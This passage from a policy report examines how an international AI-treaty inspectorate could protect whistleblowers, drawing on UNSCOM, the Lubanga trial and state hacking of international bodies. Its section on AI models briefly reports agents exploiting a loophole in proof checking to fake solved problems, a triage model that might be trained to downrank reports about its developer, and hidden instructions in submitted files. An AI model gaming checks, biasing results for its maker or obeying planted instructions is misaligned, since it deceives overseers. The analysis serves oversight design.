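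There are good reasons for both clauses. Scher and colleagues expect states to struggle to gather intelligence in places such as a rival's military facilities. People working there may fear superintelligence, and protection makes it safer for them to speak. The sharing clause reflects a belief that the United States and China will each insist on checking compliance through their own analysis. Separate checks could also catch something the technical body misses, and full disclosure makes it harder for the body's staff to hide evidence that embarrasses one side.

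A lawyer could reconcile the clauses by arguing that the specific promise about identity overrides the general duty to share. The body would then delete the source's name and pass on the rest. That would not protect the source at the invented lab, because the copied paragraph narrows the suspects to three. The draft also requires states to set up domestic reporting channels that connect to the body's own, so an employee who uses one may be reporting to the government that is hiding the run.

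The simplest fix is to exempt reports, correspondence with sources and the readers' notes from the sharing duty. Both governments would still receive everything the inspectors find. They might suspect the body of labelling inconvenient evidence as source material, so a judge from a country without a frontier lab could check a random sample of the withheld files. This would add one reader to those files, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

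The inspectorate could also let the source decide which governments may see a report, just as intelligence services control who receives their material. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting this "third party rule" to protect secrets that emerge during verification. By default, no government should see an individual source's report, since a frightened engineer may not think through which governments to allow.

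Withholding a report only from the state it concerns would be a poor compromise. The inspectorate would send reports about American labs to China and reports about Chinese labs to the United States. Every source would then be giving information to a foreign power, making them much easier to charge with espionage, and the two governments could later trade the files.

The United States and China would both have to accept an exception, but each has something to gain from it. Under the present text, few Chinese engineers would report to a body that passes their reports to Beijing, so the United States would learn little from its right to see everything. China would learn little about American labs for the same reason. With the exception, each government would give up access to reports about its own labs for a better chance of learning about the other's violations. A government that planned to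 cheat would have reason to oppose the exception.

### Spies inside international bodies

A legal exception stops governments from demanding the files openly, but they can still send somebody to get them.

In 2022 a man who said he was a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira was about to start an internship at the International Criminal Court. According to the Dutch security service, AIVD (2022), he was Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The court was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and in the 2008 war in Georgia. An internship would have given Cherkasov access to the court's building and computer systems, and a chance to recruit informants. The Dutch authorities refused him entry in April and put him on the first flight back to Brazil.

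The court had already accepted Cherkasov (DutchNews.nl, 2022), so its own recruitment checks had missed him. Such a cover identity generally takes years to build, according to AIVD, and a routine check on an intern is unlikely to expose one. The court had to rely on its host state's security service. An AI inspectorate might have to do the same, although that service is also one of the parties it needs to keep out. Compartmentation would limit the damage, because an intern with a building pass still could not open a report. The triage unit should take no interns and have its own offices and network.

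A government that helps run an inspection may be able to spy through it without using a false identity. Governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's staff and supplied much of its equipment. The United States used UNSCOM for at least two eavesdropping operations.

UNSCOM inspectors secretly installed equipment that the United States used to monitor the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces intermittently for nearly three years, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). The inspectors wanted to know how Iraq hid evidence before they arrived. UN officials suspected Iraqi officials assigned to the UN of passing on the inspectors' movements, according to a January 1999 press report archived by Global Policy Forum. US officials called the intelligence they received a by-product of the inspections, *'Spying' by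 UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported.

The other operation apparently took place without UNSCOM's knowledge. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a *Washington Post* report that relied on unnamed US officials. According to the report, American technicians installed equipment to transmit pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras and hid antennas in it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate. The UN Secretary-General and both men who had led UNSCOM denied knowing about it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known.

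The hidden antennas are the more worrying precedent for an AI inspectorate, because tampered equipment can expose sources even if every employee is loyal. The inspectorate should buy its computers from ordinary shops and take some apart to check for tampering. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC used encryption that a member state had helped to provide. They accepted that the most capable countries might be able to read their messages, because their priority was to keep the messages from Iraq. An AI inspectorate cannot accept that risk, because it would be inspecting those countries.

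In March 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible. It also wanted the relationship with intelligence providers to be "one-way only", according to the UK's Iraq Inquiry. UNMOVIC adopted both ideas. Only its chairman and one office could receive intelligence from governments, and UNMOVIC gave none in return. UNMOVIC acknowledges that this may have discouraged some governments from sharing, though it could not tell how much they held back. An AI inspectorate should accept that loss, because a triage unit that exchanges information with intelligence services will sooner or later reveal something about a source.

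### Vetting people from inspected states

Vetting can confirm an applicant's identity and employment history, and look for debts or unexplained gaps. But an inspectorate has no police records and must ask the applicant's home government for them. If that government is under inspection, a good reference may show only that the applicant is loyal to it. Vetting also cannot predict whether someone will later coerce the applicant, for example by threatening their parents.

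Excluding all Americans and Chinese would deprive the inspectorate of much of the world's expertise in frontier AI. UNMOVIC faced a similar shortage, because people with hands-on experience of producing chemical and biological weapons came from very few states. A UN body must also recruit from as wide a range of countries as possible, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC* page. A better rule is to let American and Chinese engineers work as analysts, who see only summaries, and to choose readers from countries without a frontier lab.

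Nobody on loan from a government should work in the triage unit. UNMOVIC's fixed-term contracts allowed its chairman to let go of staff who performed poorly, but such contracts are a bad fit for the staff who read reports, because someone who must find a job at home in two years has a reason to please the government there. These readers need long contracts and a pension that their own government cannot take away.

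Some spies will get in anyway. Suppose a unit has eight readers, two of whom spy for the same government, and software picks a random pair to read each report. Of the 28 possible pairs, 13 include at least one spy, so the government would see about 46% of the reports. The spies could suppress a report only if they were both picked to read it, which would happen with less than 4% of reports.

The unit can look for leaks by giving each pair an invented report about a different site. If a lab suddenly moves equipment out of one of those sites, the pair that read about it comes under suspicion. The invented reports must not point to particular employees, or a government might punish someone who never wrote to the inspectorate.

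### How many reports, and how many staff

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, rewards people whose tips lead to large penalties. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 whistleblower tips, including about 12,000 from two people. The law firm Phillips & Cohen puts the total, with other complaints and referrals, at 53,753. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports that the SEC filed 456 enforcement actions that year, or one for every 118 submissions.

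That ratio is a poor guide to the share of useful tips, because many actions begin without a tip and cases can take years. The SEC granted rewards in 31 cases, but it pays them only when penalties exceed $1 million. The World Bank's figures, given earlier, are more helpful. About 9% of complaints were actionable, and external investigations equalled 1.5% of the total.

For a rough estimate, assume that 10% of reports to the inspectorate deserve a technical assessment and 2% become full cases. Two readers spend half an hour each on every report, an assessment takes 40 hours of staff time, and a full case takes another 200. A full-time employee works 1,500 hours a year.

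| Reports a year | First reading | Assessments | Full cases | Total | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 hours | 1,200 hours | 1,200 hours | 2,700 hours | 1.8 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 hours | 12,000 hours | 12,000 hours | 27,000 hours | 18 |

A unit that receives 300 reports still needs more than two people. Keeping two readers on duty every day takes four, allowing for leave. With two analysts, a security engineer and somebody to help sources in danger, the smallest sensible unit has about eight staff. At 3,000 reports, about 20 should be enough. The time estimates behind these figures are guesses, and the staffing needed depends heavily on how many reports are serious. If the shares of serious reports were 20% and 4%, 3,000 reports would need 34 people instead of 18.

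A few persistent senders could overwhelm such a unit. At one hour per report, the 12,000 tips from the SEC's two most prolific senders would occupy eight full-time staff for a year, and an inspected state could deliberately flood the unit with reports. The SEC can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for rewards, but an inspectorate cannot bar anonymous senders. The inspectorate could read reports with proof of employment first, and use one-time tags to limit how many new reports each employee can send in a quarter.

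Understaffing also reduces future reporting because, according to Beri and Baker, effective processing is important for attracting more tips. It can endanger sources too. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC never planned properly for the volume of material they received, so some documents were misplaced, lost or stolen. States seek such papers, as Iran did when it acquired confidential documents from nuclear inspectors. The unit needs a complete register of its files before the first report arrives.

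### AI models as translators and sorters

With AI models, the inspectorate could need fewer staff and show each report to fewer people. UN inspectors in Iraq never had enough interpreters who understood both the technology and local usage, and a second translator often read a document differently from the first. With the offline translation model proposed earlier, the inspectorate would not need to add a reader for each language. If two models translate a sentence differently, a human translator can check that sentence without seeing the rest of the report.

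Sorting is riskier, because a model may wrongly set a report aside without anyone noticing. If 300 of 3,000 reports deserve an assessment and the model discards 5% of those, the unit loses 15 useful reports, one of which might be the only warning of a hidden run. The model should therefore decide only the order in which people read the reports. This also limits the harm if a sender hides instructions to the model in a file.

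Many of the most capable models belong to companies the inspectorate would inspect, and a company can read what customers send to its servers. After OpenAI admitted reporting some users' conversations to the police, Futurism quoted a public defender who worried about lawyers using such models to sift evidence. If the inspectorate used ChatGPT to sort reports, OpenAI could read an accusation against itself before any inspector did.

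Whoever controls the triage model can also change what the readers see. Krebs on Security (2026) describes hundreds of exposed servers running OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can handle its owner's messages. An intruder could filter out messages or alter the assistant's replies before the owner saw them. A lab that ran the triage model could do the same with reports about its own work.

Running a downloaded model offline prevents leaks, but its developer could still have trained it to rank reports about the developer low. The unit can test for this with pairs of invented reports that differ only in the lab's name. It can also compare rankings from models built in rival countries. These tests could miss a bias that only a rare phrase triggers, so people should eventually read every report.

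### Reports written by AI agents

Some reports may come from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In September 2026 two hotlines opened for agents to report misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). The Ukrainian article *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026) describes how they work. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, designed one for agents that are allowed only to fetch web pages. The agent puts its message in the web address it requests, so the hotline's server receives the message with the request. The other, agenthotline.ai, accepts reports from agents and people, and agents can send one with a single typed command.

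Some evidence suggests that agents would use such a channel. In a Google DeepMind experiment that Сизов also describes, 100 agents were working on mathematical problems when one found a loophole in the checking. Cheating spread, and the group "solved" 34 extremely hard problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents opposed the cheating by checking the false proofs, warning others and complaining to the organisers. Those who got no support complained through a tool for reporting software faults.

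AI agents could tell an inspectorate about work that few people see. But they have almost no anonymity from their developer, which can log every address they request. The same logs may show which employee started an agent, so its report could bring suspicion on someone who knew nothing about it.

Reports from agents are also hard to authenticate. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier reproduces a message whose sender claimed to be an autonomous copy of Claude with $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. A person could have written it. Even a report that does come from an agent may describe events that never happened, because researchers test models with invented evidence of wrongdoing. In *t3dotgg/SnitchBench*, Willison describes a benchmark that measures whether models report such evidence to the authorities. If an agent in a similar test had a real internet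 connection, it could send the inspectorate a detailed account of a fictional crime.

The triage unit should keep reports from AI agents in a separate queue and give no extra weight to large numbers of them, since a thousand copies of one model can make the same mistake. The form for AI agents should include fields for the time of the training run, the data centre's job number and the hash of a log file, all of which inspectors could check on site.

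## Acting on a report without exposing its source

An inspection can expose a source even if nobody outside the triage unit sees the report. A government that is hiding a training run will wonder why inspectors came to that particular data centre and asked about a particular month. It can then estimate the likelihood that somebody talked.

### What the inspectors' arrival reveals

Assume that in any year a site has a 5% chance of a tip-led inspection, meaning one made because of a report, and independently a 20% chance of a random one. The chance of at least one inspection is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. If inspectors come, the probability that a report brought them is therefore 5/24, or about 21%. With a tip-led chance *t* and a random chance *r*, the general formula is

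*t* / (1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *r*)).

To keep the result under 10%, the inspectorate would have to raise the random rate to about 47%.

The next table shows that suspicion divided equally, first among the twelve people at the hypothetical lab who knew about the hidden run, then among the three who had opened the file.

| Yearly chance of a random inspection | Probability that a report led to the visit | Suspicion of each of the twelve | Suspicion of each of the three |
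|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 8.3% | 33% |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9% | 11% |
| 20% | 21% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 15% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| 47% | 10% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

A modest programme of random inspections would protect the twelve from a security service that acts on any suspicion above 5%, but protecting the three would require a random inspection rate of about 30%.

These figures are too favourable to the inspectorate, because 5% is an average over honest and dishonest sites. A government that knows it is cheating at this site will think a report more likely from there than from elsewhere. If it puts the chance at 20%, the probability that somebody talked is 35% even with a random rate of 47%, and each of the three is again well above the threshold.

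Random inspections also protect a source only if the site could have been drawn. If the hidden run is in an undeclared warehouse, inspectors who go there are almost certainly acting on information, though it could have come from a satellite or a foreign intelligence service. The inspectorate could add some undeclared buildings with large power connections to the draw, if the agreement allows it.

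Governments will want proof that the draw is fair, since an inspectorate could harass a country with visits it falsely calls random. A public lottery would provide that proof, but it would also reveal which visits had another cause, such as a report. The draw should therefore stay secret, and a few outside auditors should check it afterwards.

### Why a precise question undoes the cover

Suppose random inspections have brought the probability that somebody talked down to 10%. The team then asks for the power records for March, the month of the hidden run. A team on a random visit might ask for those records 2% of the time, and a team acting on a report 80%. The request is 40 times as likely if somebody talked, so it raises the probability from 10% to 82% and cancels the benefit of the random inspections. The probability of being the source is now 6.8% for each of the twelve and 27% for each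 of the three.

To protect the source, inspectors should request the same records at every site. If every team copies a full year of power readings, job logs and staff rosters, a request for the March records won't stand out. The team should study the copies off site, so that nobody there can see which pages it examines.

Choosing buildings raises the same difficulty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows "random selective access", in which the inspected state asks inspectors to pick a given number or percentage of buildings. This is meant to protect the state's secrets, but it can also help conceal a source. If the team picks five of twenty buildings and includes the right one, a random choice would have included it a quarter of the time, so the probability that somebody talked rises only from 10% to 31%.

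The same rules would put sources at risk if an AI agreement copied them. Inspectors must use only the methods necessary to clarify the concern, in the least intrusive way possible, and must give the state a plan naming the areas they want to enter. These limits are a sensible way to protect a chemical company's trade secrets, but they also push inspectors towards narrow questions, which give a source away. An AI agreement should instead set a minimum set of records that inspectors collect on every visit, and treat that set as the least intrusive option.

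### Finding the same fact another way

If an inspectorate can find a violation without relying on the report, it can justify a visit without mentioning the source. Baker and colleagues argue that each of their six layers of verification, if fully built, could check compliance on its own. A report about unexplained power use could therefore prompt an analyst to check the power meters, the network taps or the logs inside the chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, which are less robust, as a supplement.

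The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make this fairly easy at declared data centres because it provides for continuous checks there. These may include resident inspectors, cameras, power and heat measurements, and reruns of declared computations. An analyst who reads the source's report could compare the March readings with the declared work without contacting anybody at the lab. The comparison fails if the lab has tampered with the meters, and then the report may be the only evidence.

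Britain used this approach in the Second World War. Its codebreakers read messages that gave the routes and sailing times of Axis supply convoys to North Africa. Sinking every convoy without warning would have suggested that the ciphers were broken, so commanders usually sent an aircraft first, where the crews would see it. The crews reported the aircraft, which gave their superiors an ordinary explanation for the attack.

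There was not always time for the flights. By some accounts, the British once attacked a convoy from Naples before any aircraft could plausibly have spotted it, then sent a radio message congratulating an invented spy in Naples, hoping the Germans would read it. An inspectorate must never invent an informant, because the police may look for a real one and arrest somebody who never reported anything.

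### What each method costs in time

Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as using thousands of AI chips for multiple months, but a well-equipped lab could finish a dangerous run in weeks. If a source reports a ten-week run halfway through, five weeks remain. The delays in the table are rough guesses.

| Method | Added delay | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checking sensor data already held | A day or two | The lab has tampered with the sensors |
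| Ordering new satellite images | Several days, more under cloud | Images show cooling and building work, not what the chips compute |
| Obtaining electricity or purchase records | Two to four weeks | The request may alert the lab |
| Using the next scheduled inspection | About ten days | The country has few scheduled inspections |
| Asking broad questions | A few extra days of analysis | The violation is in a record outside the standard set |
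| Waiting for a second report | Unknown | Nobody else writes |

The ten-day figure is for a country with 40 large data centres. At a random inspection rate of 47% a year, it would receive 19 random inspections a year, or one every 19 days. After receiving a report, the inspectorate would wait just under ten days on average for the next random inspection, and could send that team to the reported site instead of the one it had drawn. The government would still see the usual number of visits at the usual intervals.

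A sensor check followed by a redirected inspection would take less than two of the five remaining weeks, while using electricity records could take nearly all of them. Once the run is complete, the lab can copy the model onto a few drives and hide them, so inspectors may be able to prove the violation but not undo it. The triage unit should estimate when a run will end and set a latest date for acting. If the run has already finished, waiting does little further harm, and the source's safety should come first.

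When only an immediate inspection would stop a prohibited training run, someone has to choose between protecting the source and enforcing the agreement. The reporting form could let sources say in advance whether inspectors may act at once and when a visit would be most dangerous for them. For example, a source who knows that a colleague is about to leave the project may prefer a one-week delay.

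### Who approves an inspection, and what they learn

A request for an inspection can reveal as much about a source as the inspection itself. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The request must include "all appropriate information" behind the concern. The head of the treaty's organisation then passes the request, with those reasons, to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. The word "appropriate" gives the requesting state some room to leave things out, but the treaty has no rule that protects an informant.

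The convention is better on approval. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes its challenge inspections from this model but reverses the vote:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
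|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | Any member state | Any member state, or the Executive Council after its own analysts raise a concern |
| Approval | Automatic unless three quarters of the council object | Every member of the council must agree; the first members are the United States and China |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after the team enters the country | 24 hours after the council calls for the inspection |
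| Inspectors | No citizens of the accusing or accused state | Approved by both the accusing and the accused state |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each member's territory, unless the council changes it |

Under the draft, the United States and China would each have to consent to being inspected. If either were hiding the run, it could refuse, and being asked would have alerted it to the suspicion. Countries outside the council would have no veto, so the rule protects the two states with the most frontier development. The draft makes this worse by requiring that all information be shared with those two states.

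Its 24-hour deadline improves on the convention's procedure, which gives the inspected state up to 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site and up to 72 more to negotiate where that edge is. With the 12 hours' notice, the state may have five days to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) sets out the longest permitted timeline, on which the inspection ends 192 hours after the team's arrival. Chemicals can leave traces for longer than that, but a lab can stop a training run and delete its logs in minutes. Even 24 hours is therefore long enough to hide the work unless sensors have already recorded it. The draft also sets no deadline for the council's decision, so the 24 hours may start late.

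The limit of 20 inspections could leave too little room for the random inspections that help conceal a source. If random inspections counted towards the limit, they would take up 19 of the 20 for the country with 40 data centres. The draft allows challenge inspections only on credible information, so it doesn't permit random ones at undeclared sites. An agreement should give the inspectorate a separate right to make unannounced visits without stating a reason, and involve the council only when a state refuses access.

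Rare inspections also put sources at risk, because a country's first challenge inspection will set off a search for whoever caused it. The convention's first 25 years passed without a challenge inspection, and in July 2025 the OPCW's head was still reporting to the council on whether staff were ready for one, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

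For requests that do reach a council, the best rule is to keep the convention's vote but give members less information. Members would learn the site, the suspected breach and whatever the inspectorate had found itself, but not whether a report existed. If the report were the only evidence, a judge from a country without a frontier lab could read it and confirm to the council that the grounds were sufficient.

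### The Lubanga case

Withholding a report protects the source, but it may also deny the accused information they could use in their defence. The International Criminal Court faced this conflict in its first trial. Thomas Lubanga, who founded and led a militia in eastern Congo, was accused of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting in 2002 and 2003. The judges halted his trial on 13 June 2008, ten days before it was due to open.

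The cause was a clause in the court's statute that lets the prosecutor promise to keep material confidential if he obtains it "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence", in other words as a lead. The ICC's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008) counts 207 items that he had received under such promises and could not give the defence. About 95 might have helped to clear Lubanga or reduce his guilt, and the other 112 were relevant to preparing his defence. The UN, which had staff working in dangerous conditions in Congo, had supplied 156 of the 207, and the prosecutor argued that he could not have begun the investigation without its help.

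Some of the material suggested that Lubanga had tried to demobilise child soldiers, or had too little control over those who committed the crimes. The prosecutor maintained that none of it would change the verdict and that the defence already had similar evidence. The judges could not check these claims, because most of the promises also barred the prosecutor from showing them the documents, and they had seen only 32, with parts blacked out.

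The judges gave three main reasons for stopping the trial. First, a fair trial includes access to evidence that may help the accused. Second, the prosecutor had routinely used the clause to collect material he hoped to present in court, when he should have used it only exceptionally, to find leads. The judges called this "a wholesale and serious abuse". Third, only judges can decide whether it is fair to withhold evidence that may help the accused, so they must see the originals. A stay did not require bad faith on the prosecutor's part.

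The deadlock ended when the providers relented. In September the judges refused to restart the trial, and the International Law Observer's *Trial Chamber maintains stay of proceedings in Lubanga case* reports that they insisted on trial and appeal judges being able to consider every document unredacted. On 13 October, according to Human Rights Watch, the prosecutor told the court that he could now provide all of them. The appeal judges upheld the original halt eight days later. JURIST's *ICC keeps Congo ex-militia leader Lubanga, but declines to lift stay* (2008) quotes them as saying that a trial without the documents would have left "a lurking doubt" about its outcome. The trial judges reviewed the material and lifted the halt on 18 November because the reasons for it had "fallen away", in the words of the ICC's *Stay of proceedings in the Lubanga case is lifted* (2008). The court convicted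 Lubanga in 2012.

The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008) also set a procedure for future cases. The judges examine the material with only the prosecutor present and decide whether the defence would normally be entitled to it. If so, the prosecutor asks the provider for consent. If the provider refuses, the judges must respect the promise, but they have to find another way to make the trial fair.

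The court halted the trial again in July 2010 because the prosecutor had not obeyed an order to disclose the identity of "intermediary 143". International Justice Monitor (2010) quotes the judges' complaint that they would lose control of the trial if the prosecutor did not comply. The appeal judges reversed the halt but confirmed that the prosecutor has to obey such orders.

### A rule for the inspectorate

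An accused state does not face prison, but it may face something worse. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members answer credible evidence of a serious violation with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. A report that the accused has never seen should not be able to start that process. The inspectorate could adapt the appeal judges' procedure as follows:

1. It uses reports only as leads, which is the use for which the court's confidentiality clause was written.
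2. Before it accuses a state, an independent judge reads the whole report and any correspondence with the source, and looks for anything that might help the accused.
3. If the judge finds something, the inspectorate looks for the same fact in records it can disclose. Failing that, it asks the source for permission to disclose a short statement of the fact.
4. If the source refuses or does not answer, the inspectorate either treats the fact as true in the state's favour or drops the part of the accusation that it affects.

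Suppose the source at the invented lab mentions that the hidden run stopped early, just below the limit in the agreement. Inspectors have found the power use but not the stopping time. The lab would badly want that detail, but only a few people know it, so disclosing it could expose the source. Under the fourth step, the inspectorate could still accuse the lab of failing to declare the run, but not of exceeding the limit. This step may sometimes let a guilty lab escape the more serious charge.

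The first page of the reporting form should mention the judge, because the UN's mistake was to accept promises that excluded the judges. The judge should have no power to give the state a name or a report. Otherwise the staff might have to choose between disobeying a judge and exposing a person, as the prosecutor did over intermediary 143.

### Is a second origin a deception?

If the inspectorate learns of a violation from a source, then finds it in satellite images and cites only the images, it misleads the accused state about why it looked. American critics call the police version of this "parallel construction". In 2013 Reuters revealed that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from wiretaps and informants, and that agents had instructions to conceal how their investigations began, sometimes from prosecutors and judges. Such concealment prevents defendants from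 challenging the legality of a wiretap they don't know about, and it would prevent the accused state from arguing that a rival forged the report.

The images may also mislead. If one data centre in ten shows a similar anomaly for innocent reasons, about four of the country's 40 will. An analyst who examines only the reported site and presents its anomaly as remarkable exaggerates the evidence, even though the image is genuine. The analyst should run the same search on all 40 sites, and inspectors should visit every site that shows the anomaly. This is fairer to the accused and protects the source better, because the government sees about five visits instead of one.

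Refusing to explain a visit is different from lying about it. The British were deceiving an enemy in wartime, whereas an inspectorate depends on the trust of the states it inspects and would lose much of that trust if they caught it in one false statement. It should tell all members at the outset that only some inspections follow from reports and that it will never reveal which. It should call every visit "unannounced" and never describe a redirected one as random. When it cites satellite images as its grounds, the judge should confirm that the images would have justified the inspection without a report.

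That answers the charge of lying, but the process is still partly unfair. A state inspected because of a forged report will never find out who smeared it. The judge, who can read the report, has to look for forgery on the state's behalf. The judge could also require the inspectorate to publish each year how many inspections prompted by reports worldwide found nothing.

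## State operations against international organisations' files

Even a carefully disguised inspection cannot protect a source if the accused state has already read the report. Governments have several ways of getting at an international organisation's files:

- In a remote intrusion, attackers break into its computers over the internet.
- In a close-access operation, they work from near its building, or near staff who are travelling, usually to get into a wireless network.
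- Interception means collecting calls or messages in transit, without entering the organisation's computers.
- In an insider theft, somebody with legitimate access copies the files.
- Pressure on a supplier means making a company that provides e-mail, software or other services hand over data or cut the organisation off.

### Break-ins over the internet

In July 2019 attackers entered a UN server in Vienna through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software. Microsoft had published a fix in February, and the UN's IT staff should have installed it within a month, according to Help Net Security's *UN hacked* (2020). The attackers then moved through the network to the UN's Geneva and human rights offices. Al Bawaba's *Hackers Infiltrate UN Offices in Geneva and Vienna* cites an internal document that listed 42 compromised servers and 25 suspicious ones. Aamir's *Report reveals hackers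 infiltrated UN servers in Geneva and Vienna last year* gives an estimate of 400 gigabytes stolen. Nobody could say how much of that was sensitive personal information.

In August the UN told its technicians to assume that the attackers controlled the entire domain, according to Adams, a technology journalist. Other staff had to reset their passwords without learning why. The public found out in January 2020, after somebody leaked an internal document to *The New Humanitarian*. The human rights office holds information from people whose own governments might punish them for supplying it. For about five months after the UN's alert, those people had no warning that they might need to take precautions.

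The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) helps people find relatives they have lost touch with in wars and disasters, so it has to keep names. In January 2022 it discovered that attackers had reached servers holding data on more than 515,000 people (ICRC, 2022). The Soufan Center (2022), a security research group, reports that the attackers exploited an unpatched critical flaw and reached encrypted data from at least 60 Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations. They had broken in on 9 November 2021, 70 days before the discovery. Encryption did not stop them because they could pose as authorised users, for whom the system decrypted the data. The ICRC publicly asked the attackers not to share, sell or leak what they had taken.

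In September 2023, the International Criminal Court (ICC) detected intruders with its own monitoring system. In *Measures taken following the unprecedented cyber-attack on the ICC* (2023), it described the purpose as espionage but could not name the attacker. The court did not disclose how the attackers got in. *ICC data breach (2023)*, an entry by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, describes it as unclear whether they took any data, though some news reports alleged a leak of highly sensitive documents. In June 2025, the court detected and contained another "sophisticated and targeted" attack, according to its *ICC detects and contains new sophisticated cyber security incident* (2025). The Record's *International Criminal Court targeted by new ‘sophisticated’ attack* reports that the court did not comment on whether the attackers had obtained information from its cases.

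None of the three organisations publicly identified a state behind these attacks. Government espionage is still a likely explanation, because the files would be more useful to a security service than to an ordinary thief. The attackers did not need extraordinary skill to get into the UN and Red Cross systems, since both organisations had left a serious flaw unpatched.

### The car outside the chemical weapons organisation

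A state can send people when remote hacking fails. In early 2018 the OPCW was testing samples from the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Computer Weekly's *Detail of Dutch reaction to Russian cyber attack made public deliberately* reports that British intelligence believed Russia first tried and failed to trick OPCW staff with targeted e-mails.

Four officers of Russia's GRU then flew to the Netherlands. They arrived on 10 April carrying diplomatic passports with almost identical serial numbers, according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). The next day they hired a Citroën C3 and scouted the area around the OPCW. Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* reports that Dutch intelligence officers were watching them the whole time.

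The men parked at the Marriott Hotel next door, with the boot of their car facing the OPCW. It held equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks, with the antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf, according to a Dutch government statement in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). At about 4:30 p.m. on Friday 13 April, Dutch military intelligence interrupted them while the equipment was running. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), the defence minister explains that the service acted before the officers could get into the OPCW's networks. It escorted them out of the country the same day.

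The officers had €20,000 and $20,000 in cash and tried to destroy their phones. They had to leave their equipment behind, and investigators found that it had been used in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia. Russia dismissed the accusations as "fantasies".

US prosecutors charged the four and three other GRU officers in October 2018. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence*, two of the four had earlier travelled to an anti-doping conference in Lausanne. They broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel hosting the conference and then into a Canadian official's laptop. Other conspirators used the official's credentials to enter a sports body's network in Canada. After The Hague, all four planned to travel to Spiez in Switzerland, where an OPCW-accredited laboratory was analysing chemical agents.

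When an AI inspectorate sends staff to conferences to meet sources, their laptops should hold no case files and have no way to log in to the triage unit, because an adversary may control the hotel's network, as in the Lausanne operation. The planned trip to Spiez suggests that a state would also target any outside expert who receives material from the inspectorate.

The OPCW escaped because its host state was watching and wanted to help. An inspectorate might not get that help if its host were hiding a violation or were an ally of the attacking state. Even a friendly host may do less against remote attacks. The Netherlands helped the ICC respond to one in 2023, but JURIST's *Netherlands dispatch* (2025) finds it unclear whether the host state's duties to the court include defending the court's networks in advance.

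### Tapped calls and a spy at NATO

Interception is hard for the victim to detect because nobody has to enter its building or computers. In December 2004 *The Washington Post* reported that the United States had intercepted dozens of calls between Iranian diplomats and Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and that officials were searching them for material that might help remove him. The newspaper learned of this from US officials rather than from the agency, whose spokesman said it had always assumed such things went on. A triage unit should assume the same and never discuss a case by telephone.

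An insider can also remain hidden for years. Rainer Rupp, a German economist who joined NATO's headquarters in Brussels in 1977, photographed secret documents for East Germany until 1989 and passed on thousands of pages. NATO did not catch him while he was spying. German authorities arrested him in 1993, after East German intelligence records helped identify him. A border check could stop the would-be ICC intern because he was still trying to get inside, but this defence does not work against a trusted employee.

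### How Iran learned the inspectors' questions

Nobody has publicly established how Iran obtained confidential IAEA papers. In its report of 31 May 2025, the agency announced "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" the agency's highly confidential documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that the matter dated back a few years. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, note that the papers included questions for upcoming inspections and that the agency did not explain how Iran got them. In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran called the accusation slanderous and unsupported by proof.

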